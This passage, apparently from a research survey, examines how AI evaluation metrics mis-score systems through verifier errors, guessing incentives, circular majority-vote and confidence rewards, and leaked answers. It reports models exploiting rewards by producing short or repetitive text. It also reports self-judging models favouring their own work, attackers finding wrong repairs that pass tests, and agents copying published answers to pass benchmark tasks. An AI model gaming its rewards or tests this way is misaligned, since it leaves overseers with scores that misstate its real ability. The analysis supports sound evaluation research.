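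*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) showed that answer-checking programs differ widely in how often they reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was certain to be an error. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from different settings of the same library. In the library's default setting, 93% of the errors involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation.

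These percentages show that a published accuracy figure depends partly on the checker's settings, which researchers seldom report. They do not measure how many marks a real model would lose, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others.

One of the four checkers never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it crashed on about 13% of the rewrites. It also accepted some wrong answers, because it tolerated an error of one part in 10,000 to allow for rounding. For reference answers of 10,000 or more, that tolerance is at least 1, so the checker accepted every answer that was off by one. Below 10,000 it accepted none, so a designer who tested it only on small numbers would have measured a false-positive rate of zero.

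Tests of computer programs usually err by accepting faulty programs, because they try only a limited set of inputs. For HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%. However, stricter tests are not always more accurate. Researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests of MBPP, a similar collection, but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were wrong.

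Gupta and Joshi also cite an automated attacker that found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure measures how often a deliberate search can find such a repair, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary wrong repair passes.

A language model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, was an exception. It passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although it was tested on different data that included artificially corrupted answers.

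The pass-rate formula shows what these rates would do to the scores of a weak system and a strong one.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Score when s = 20% | Score when s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 18% | 72% |
| Model judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 44% | 74% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 14% | 49% |

The rule-based checker and the model judge give almost the same score for the strong system, but they differ by 26 points for the weak system, where most of what the judge passes is wrong. A team that compared them only on its best model might wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable.

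Adding judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Verifiers can have low error rates when the correct result is precisely defined. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier for scientific computing that made nine mistakes in 1,200 audit cases, accepting three invalid outputs and rejecting six valid ones. In all six rejections, the verifier failed to recognise a surface because a program had divided it into a different mesh.

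An audit of a fixed set of outputs may also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, working without an answer key, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. If it passed 95% of correct answers from both models, and each model was right 20% of the time, the weak model would score 45% and the strong one 85%. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so even a single model's scores would need different corrections for different problems.

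### Successes that score as failures

A score that is too low may attract less suspicion than one that is too high, because failure looks like a limitation of the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that such errors can persist even after a benchmark has been reviewed. The benchmark's 500 problems had passed an earlier clean-up, in which three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

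In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One problem involved adding support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed before its behaviour was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

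OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those without guessing the hidden requirements, the highest possible score without guessing would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap to 100% may have come from the tests. Some models did pass nearly impossible problems, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training. Together with the Seaborn repair, the audit shows that one benchmark can both pass wrong repairs and reject correct ones. These errors may partly cancel in the average score, but that does not make the individual verdicts more reliable.

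Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the same problem in agents that browse the web and operate desktop software. Two language models reviewed 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks' verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was impossible in another 4.7%.

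The causes varied by benchmark. WebArena rejected five acceptable results out of 23, including a correct list of book recommendations. Five of 23 AssistantBench tasks were broken, including a restaurant search that ran into a failed search engine and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks particular records in a business database. The ranking of the benchmarks is uncertain because there were so few runs from each.

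Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their figures can't show whether the scores were too low overall. An audit by Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's scoring also passes some wrong answers.

The 10.7% figure is the share of recorded failures that were really successes. It differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of successes that the verifier rejects. Suppose an agent scores 40%, all its passes are genuine, and 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes. Of every 100 attempts, 60 count as failures and about six of those are successes, so the verifier has missed six out of 46 successes, or 14%. Under the same assumptions, it misses about ten out of 20 successes, or about half, for an agent that scores 10%.

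Confusing these two kinds of rate can reverse the direction of a correction. Zhu and colleagues show how to adjust scores on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, for an estimated 11.65% of wrong reference answers. They treat this as the chance that any verdict, pass or fail, is wrong, which lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%. If 11.65% is instead the rate at which the verifier misjudges both correct and incorrect queries, inverting the formula raises the same score to 82%. The upward correction is probably closer to the truth for a system that is usually right, because a wrong reference answer rejects correct queries and accepts only those that share its mistake.

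A task that no system ever passes may be producing false failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, for example, asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. False failures can also arise before scoring. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes software that silently cuts off the end of a long prompt, so that the model is marked wrong on a question it never received.

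Correcting grading errors by hand can change the conclusions drawn from a benchmark. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard tracks how well agents reproduce the results of published research. Its maintainers declared the benchmark solved after two changes: Claude Opus 4.5 was run with different supporting software and did far better, and they corrected a few grading errors. The announcement does not separate the effects of these two changes.

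Whether a score is wrong sometimes depends on the goal. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers Claude's solution better for the customer. If the goal was to help the customer, the failing grade was a false negative, but the airline might have agreed with it.

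### Scoring rules that pay for guessing

A metric can be miscalibrated even if its verifier never makes a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine the most common rule for scoring answers, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

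Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its judging instructions that response might still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets ten right by luck, and scores 70. If the test is meant to measure knowledge, those ten answers are false successes. The test has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.25, so inverting the pass-rate formula recovers the true figure: (70 − 25) ÷ 0.75 = 60.

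A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If an error costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > k ÷ (k + 1).

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the designer sets k = t ÷ (1 − t).

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

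The two models in the example tie at 60 when the penalty is 1/3, but the guesser falls to 40 when the penalty is 1. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it to 3. A test that used a penalty of 2 would be miscalibrated, because it would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

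Several Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, the ranking depends on a rule missing from the instructions, since harsher penalties favour models that decline more often. Some researchers omit the rule deliberately. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies an undisclosed penalty of 4 to commercial systems that search documents before answering, to measure how readily they decline questions in normal use. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead states the penalty in the prompt and varies only its size, so that any systematic change in how often a model declines can be attributed to the penalty.

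The penalty is difficult to choose. Ideally it would match the harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a quiz and a prescription. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general benchmark and accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. They also acknowledge that many replies are not simply right, wrong or "I don't know". A biography may contain one false date among 50 correct facts, and a good reply to an ambiguous question may be a clarifying question.

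The thresholds also assume that the verifier is accurate. If it makes errors, an answer's chance of passing is FPR + J·p, and answering scores better on average than abstaining only when that chance exceeds t. With the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, even a model that was certain of its answer would have only an 89.6% chance of passing. A penalty of 9 requires 90%, so the model would do better to say "I don't know" every time. The model judge that passed a third of wrong answers has the opposite effect, and with a penalty of 1 it lowers the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 33%. Designers therefore need to know the verifier's error rates before they set a penalty.

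### When guessing becomes exploitation

Language models give confident wrong answers even before anyone trains them on a test score. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to a large body of text will generally make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some guesses about such facts will be right by luck, so a test of knowledge will credit the model with facts it doesn't know, even if it was never trained on the score.

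Guessing becomes exploitation when training makes it more common because it increases reward. Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a hard question four times, with one lucky guess, one wrong guess and two answers of "I don't know". If only the correct answer earns a point, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6, so the update discourages each "I don't know" as much as the wrong guess. If the wrong guess instead loses 3 points and "I don't know" still scores 0, the lucky guess gets +1, the wrong guess about −1.7 and each "I don't know" about +0.3. Lucky guesses are still reinforced, but if most guesses are wrong, training over many questions favours declining to answer.

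Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive helps to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have tried to train the habit out of them. They base this on the scoring rules, not on an experiment that trained the same model with and without a penalty. Their analysis shows that guessing improves scores, but not how much the scoring added to a given model's guessing.

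## Circular metrics

Researchers can measure a verifier's error rates when they have something more reliable to compare it with, such as an engineer's review of each program. A circular metric has no outside reference, because its standard comes from the thing it is checking. For example, if a teacher marks an exam with an answer key copied from one of the students, that student gets full marks, and so does anyone who made the same mistakes.

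### Older versions of the problem

Personnel psychologists call one version of this problem criterion contamination. They check whether a hiring test works by comparing its scores with a later measure of job performance (the criterion), often a supervisor's rating. Supervisors who have seen the test scores may rate the high scorers more generously, and the test will then appear to predict performance when it has only influenced the ratings. The American telephone company AT&T guarded against this in a study of its young managers that began in 1956. It gave them tests and group exercises but kept the results from their bosses, so the results could not influence later promotions.

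In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when the result of a diagnostic test helps to decide who counts as having the disease. A blood test for galactomannan, a substance in the cell walls of the mould *Aspergillus*, can reveal a dangerous lung infection. Consensus criteria published in 2002 counted a positive result as evidence of that infection. Under those criteria, a leukaemia patient with a suggestive lung scan and no other trace of the mould had a "probable" infection if the test was positive and only a "possible" one if it was negative. A study that used the "probable" cases to judge the test's accuracy would therefore count some false positives as correct.

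In neuroscience, "double dipping" means using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. A brain scan records activity in tens of thousands of small volumes. A researcher might pick the volumes that respond most strongly to faces and then report how strongly they respond to faces. Random noise will have raised the readings of some of those volumes, so the reported response is inflated. *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in a year. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the volumes with one half of the data and measuring the response in the other half.

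### How shared mistakes hide

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A judge answers the same questions, also gets 80 right, and passes the model's answer whenever the two agree. If their errors are independent, the judge passes 80% of the model's 80 right answers and 20% of its 20 wrong ones, or 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 94%.

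Now suppose the judge is a copy of the model. It passes all 100 answers, of which 80% are right, so a pass adds no information. A judge could also fall between these extremes.

| Model's 20 mistakes that the judge shares | Answers passed | Passed answers that are right | Youden's index J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68 | 94% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 80 | 88% | 0.38 |
| 20 (a copy) | 100 | 80% | 0 |

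The judge is 80% accurate in every row, so testing only the judge would not distinguish the three cases. The model's score rises as the judge becomes less informative, so the model looks best on scores alone when its judge is a copy. Comparing the model's answers with the judge's cannot reveal the mistakes they share, so finding them requires a third source whose errors have other causes.

### When the commonest answer becomes the label

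Training with verifiable rewards normally requires an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with labels derived from the model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. The training algorithm, GRPO, then uses 32 of the answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

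Zuo and colleagues applied the method to AIME 2024, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although Gupta and Joshi caution that the problems may have been in the model's earlier training data. At the start, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

The two figures are compatible because most wrong answers still get the right reward when the label is wrong. In an invented example, the model answers a problem 16 times, and the correct answer is 204. Two of its answers are 180, and the other 14 are all wrong and all different. The label becomes 180, the most common answer. The two answers of 180 wrongly earn 1 and the other 14 correctly earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards (87.5%) are right.

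A correct label makes every reward correct. If 37 of 100 problems have correct labels and the other 63 resemble the invented one, the share of correct rewards is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875, or 92%. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still gives a correct reward. Real groups of answers are less tidy, but they did find widely scattered answers, with the untrained model's most common answer making up only 16.6% of its predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives a model its rewards as messages in the prompt, found a similar gap on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct.

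A reward accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it looks. If a model is right 12.9% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer gets 87% of the rewards right but gives the model nothing to learn from. The share of rewarded answers that are right matters more. Suppose that 5 of the 16 answers are right in each of the 37 correctly labelled groups, which puts the toy model's accuracy at about 12%. Over all 100 problems, 185 right answers and 126 wrong ones then earn a reward, so about 41% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

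GRPO also reinforces the wrong answers more strongly, because rewards are rarer in their groups. Each rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 when 2 of 16 answers earn a reward, but only about +1.5 when 5 of 16 do.

Taking more votes solves part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, which a larger sample corrects, but that answer may also be wrong. If 204 is correct but a model answers 180 half the time and 204 40% of the time, a few votes may happen to favour 204, while thousands will almost certainly favour 180, the wrong label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards information about the spread of answers. An answer becomes the label whether it wins with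 2 votes out of 16 or with 15.

### What optimisation adds

The 126 false successes in the toy example exist before the first update, so circularity alone accounts for them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what training then does to the model's answers. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a question. Training raises the reward but also carries a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. The policy that best balances the two gives the most common answer with a new probability p′, where

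p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p ÷ (1 − p).

Each full round multiplies the odds on the most common answer by the same factor, e^(1/β). If the factor is 2 and the answer starts at 40%, the next four rounds take it to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. A real update moves the odds in the same direction, but not as far. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. He et al. prove that if the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

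Applied to the 100 toy problems, with labels that never change, this process gives the following result.

| | Before training | When all 16 answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 37% | 37% |
| Average reward | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Real successes, as a share of answers | 12% | 37% |
| False successes, as a share of answers | 8% | 63% |
| Correct rewards | 92% | 37% |

Real success triples, which helps explain why the method can work so well. False success grows about eightfold to 63 percentage points, of which 8 are inherited and 55 come from optimisation. The accuracy of the rewards falls from 92% to 37% even though the labels are no worse. Most rewards had been correct because the wrong answers were scattered, and training removed that scatter.

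He and colleagues saw the same divergence when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, training with majority-vote rewards worked as well as training with an answer key, as measured on three competition tests. Then the reward kept rising while its accuracy and the test results fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

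Gupta and Joshi also cite a run from another study where the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. The toy example can't produce this fall because its real success rate only rises, so the labels must have become worse. One network answers all the questions, so an update that makes it more confident about one problem can change its answers to others and create new wrong majorities.

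The same spillover can improve the labels. On another set of competition problems, Zuo and colleagues trained a model whose average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the initial accuracy of its majority votes. Becoming more confident in its first majority answers could not have raised the model's accuracy above theirs. The benefit depended on what the model already knew. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, compared with 17 on the hardest.

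The damage depends on the size of the training set. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. By their measure, training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. They suggest that the model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour.

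A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the reward was approaching its maximum although none of the labels was correct. Almost every reward was therefore given for a wrong answer, so the reward was useless as a measure of success on these problems. The model still improved on two separate competition tests.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. Suppose a model answers six problems correctly 60% of the time and four others 30% of the time, for an average of 48%. If training makes it always right on the six and always wrong on the four, the average rises to 60%, but the model can no longer solve four problems it used to solve occasionally. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this kind of loss. Gupta and Joshi report that the three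 models tested lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on just 0.7%, even though their average accuracy did not fall.

That paper's method tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the label changes. Neither measure needs an answer key, but a stable wrong majority can look the same as a stable right one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilising methods without an outside signal can delay a collapse but cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus.

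### Rewards for confidence

Some circular rewards are based on the model's confidence instead of a vote. Self-certainty, for example, is high when the model strongly favours a few possible next words over all the others. Like a majority vote, it tends to reinforce what the model already prefers. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward based on the probability the model assigned to its own text. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

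Optimisation also adds faults specific to each reward. When the reward was the total probability of an answer, the model began writing very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. When the reward was low average uncertainty across the text, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Both are cases of exploitation, because the reward made the fault more common.

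Self-certainty declined more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe one study where a model exploited a fixed self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, but training remained stable for 150 steps when the scorer was updated along with the model. Longer runs elsewhere still collapsed, so updating the scorer may only have delayed the failure.

### Models that judge themselves

A language model can also write a test, take it and grade it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 short texts in each of several languages, including Bemba and Aymara, which have little written material online. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

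| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative figure means that the model favours itself. Self-bias is −0.55 for Claude (1.12 − 1.67), −0.29 for GPT and −0.26 for Gemini.

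To separate the effects of writing the test and grading it, the researchers had an unrelated scoring program grade translations of texts the models had written. Self-bias fell to −0.24 for GPT, −0.12 for Gemini and −0.09 for Claude. GPT's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from writing the test, and Claude's mostly from grading it.

The models' bias towards themselves did not require a strategy. In languages they handled poorly, each used a narrow range of phrases, even though the instructions asked for varied topics and styles. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive, and models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias somewhat.

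The study treats the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, but those models have biases of their own. Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish, for which the models had more material to learn from, but the researchers found self-bias in open-ended chat as well as translation.

### Can a better judge break the circle?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that improving the judge cannot remove the circularity. In the paper's example, an agent consults a "risk expert" that is really another language model. The second model rates the risk as high, and the agent's software records that rating the same way as a sensor reading. The agent then cites the rating as evidence, although neither model has observed anything new.

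Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem assumes that the software treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets those results influence which claims it accepts. Such software can treat one model's opinion as confirmation of another's. Using a stronger expert would improve the opinion but would not make it an observation. They propose that software should distinguish tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, from tools that generate text, and should never record generated text as an observation. The paper contains no experiments.

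Some benchmark builders reply that using models from different developers avoids this circularity. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. They tested seven models on about a tenth of the questions, and three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, compared the answers with the references. Naser and colleagues argue that the question writer, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline".

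That separation is incomplete, because the question writer, one of the judges and the top-ranked model, GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. This does not prove that GPT-5's lead was undeserved, and the ranking stayed the same whichever judge the researchers used, which suggests that no single judge's bias decided it. But all three judges worked from the same reference answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that those answers were correct.

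Naser and colleagues also tried to estimate the maximum share of wrong references. They reasoned that if a reference was wrong, a leading model would answer correctly and receive a low score. Such low scores occurred on 1.7% of the questions, which they took as an upper bound. The bound fails if leading models make the same mistakes as the question writer. If 5% of the references were wrong and the leading models repeated two-thirds of those mistakes, the method would still flag only 1.7% of the questions.

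*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for separating the models. The paper tests automatically written questions for checking whether a long report covers the important facts. Ten of the 59 report-writing systems in its main test used a method that plans a report around likely questions of this kind, and all ten ran on the language model Llama. These systems received inflated scores when Llama also wrote the test questions.

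This cluster disappeared when Claude wrote the questions. Agreement between the resulting ranking of all 59 systems and the one produced by human-written questions also rose from 0.32 to 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Part of the improvement may reflect better questions, since Llama's were less tailored to what the reader wanted. Li and colleagues expect the inflation to return if Claude wrote both the reports and the questions.

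Separating the models removes only the mistakes unique to one of them. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula gives the effective number of votes as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, assumed to be the same for every pair. Nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be equivalent to only 2.3. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

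Romanchuk and Bondar are right that adding or improving judges may not remove a shared error, but they go too far in giving a judge's opinion no weight. The independent judge in the yes-or-no example made no observations and was wrong a fifth of the time, yet its pass raised the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 94%. The builders are right that using a different model as the judge can help, but a model from a different developer does not necessarily make independent errors. Testing for independence requires comparing the errors of the judge and the model it judges on questions with known answers.

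### Checks from outside the model

A small amount of outside verification can prevent much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which the model's majority vote proposes an answer and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, must accept a proof of it. One model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks with this check and 35.56 with rewards based on the true answers. Two other models also did about as well with the check as with the true answers.

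Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a language model first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and it can make mistakes. Only 84.5% of the answers this pipeline accepted were correct. The Lean check probably helps because a faulty translation or a missing proof has a different cause from a popular wrong answer, so the two errors coincide less often.

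People can also supply some of the answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted them, but not when they chose them at random. A label adds little where the majority answer is already right. On MATH-500, one study found that the majority was wrong on about 26% of the problems, so about three in four random labels would only have confirmed the majority answer.

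Even an inaccurate check can be useful if it adds new information. In another study, researchers used a tool to check answers and gave those that passed extra weight in a vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, but the weighted vote did better than an ordinary majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse. A weak check can tip a close vote toward the correct answer, but using it as a filter may remove too many correct answers.

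A model can sometimes usefully check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination such as 3 × (7 + 1) = 24 requires a search, but checking it requires only arithmetic. Rewarding two small models according to their own judgements of their solutions led to higher accuracy than rewarding them for confidence. The accuracy of the rewards dropped at about step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while real success continued to rise. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both checking prompts tested, but the untuned version succeeded with only one.

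## Pre-labelled metrics

A metric is pre-labelled when the answer exists before the system starts work, and either the system can match that answer without the ability the score is supposed to measure or the answer is wrong. Such a metric can give credit for an ability the system lacks, even with accurate tests and an independent judge. An arithmetic exam with a fixed answer key still measures arithmetic, as long as the pupils have to do the sums to match it.

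| Source of the problem | What a high score shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The system can read the answer in its inputs or look it up | The system can find and use the answer | The system could have worked it out |
| The label comes from people who already suspected the outcome, and the inputs contain signs of their suspicion | The system agrees with those people | The system could have told them anything new |
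| The answer key is wrong | The system's answers match the key | The answers are correct |

### Answers within reach

One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asks an agent to train the smallest possible neural network that can judge positions in the board game Connect-3. Shao and colleagues found the correct labels for the test positions in a file that the agent could open. A program that copied the labels from this file would have had perfect accuracy with no parameters, the best possible result for size. They had no evidence that the agent did this.

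In other cases the answer is on the web. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built to test expert-level scientific reasoning. Its research problems are open-ended, and each has a 10-point marking scheme on which 7 points count as a success. To reduce the chance that models had already seen the answers, the scientists had to write new problems, and reviewers checked for direct overlap with earlier work.

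The answer to a newly written question can already be in the literature. One sample problem names a polymer, maleimide polyacetylene, describes the two stages of its synthesis and asks why the method works. A paper reporting that synthesis would presumably explain much of the reason.

OpenAI ran its own tests without web browsing, but Shao and colleagues audited 960 runs in which agents could search for sources, half by GPT-5.5 and half by Kimi-k2.6. Of the 494 runs that passed, an auditing program flagged 331 (67.0%) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The rates for the two models, 65.0% and 69.7%, did not differ significantly.

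FrontierScience was an extreme case. The program flagged fewer than 10% of runs in most of the other benchmarks in the audit, and none in several. AutoLab's nearly identical figure, 66.7%, is the share of tasks that contained a shortcut, whether or not an agent took it.

The auditing program is itself an imperfect metric. Shao and colleagues compared it with their own labels for 53 FrontierScience runs. The agent had transcribed a source in 38 of these, and the program caught 29, a recall of 0.76. It wrongly flagged two other runs, for a precision of 0.94. Because it missed nine transcriptions and wrongly flagged only two runs, 67.0% is probably too low. If the 53 runs are typical, about 310 of the 331 flagged runs were real transcriptions, and these were about 76% of all transcriptions. The total would then be about 406, or 82% of the passing runs. This estimate is rough because only 12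 of the hand-labelled runs were genuine derivations. In the remaining three, the model had recalled the answer from memory without using tools, which the program does not count.

Shao and colleagues report that removing access to the answer lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. They say the comparison uses the same tasks, so the gap should not simply reflect easier questions having papers that are easier to find. But if the lower-scoring agents could have searched and failed to find the paper, they may also have been less thorough in other ways. Rerunning every agent with the web blocked would give a cleaner estimate.

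Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller figure in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested agents on six medical benchmarks and estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. They distinguish three levels of leak: search results that point to the benchmark or to exam websites, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

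The 0.447 compares runs that used a source with runs that did not, while the 4% is an effect on a whole benchmark, which depends on both how many questions have leaked and how much each leak helps. On MedXpertQA, one of the medical benchmarks, an agent answered 73% of questions correctly when it had retrieved the answer, compared with 44% when it had seen only links to suspicious sites. But it retrieved the answers to just 23 of 2,450 questions, so the gap added only about 0.3 points to the overall score.

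On an older benchmark, MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. The leaks could raise its score less there, because it answered about 85% of the other questions correctly. The 4% estimate comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. The researchers detected leaked answers for only three of them, so those answers could account for no more than about two percentage points.

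### When nobody forbade the search

Scientists look things up in their own work, and a chemist who asked an assistant to explain a synthesis would be glad if it found the published explanation, and might be annoyed if it spent hours deriving it again. If the goal is a correct explanation, the transcribed answer is a success. The agent had a search tool, and it broke no rule by using it if nobody had told it not to look for the source.

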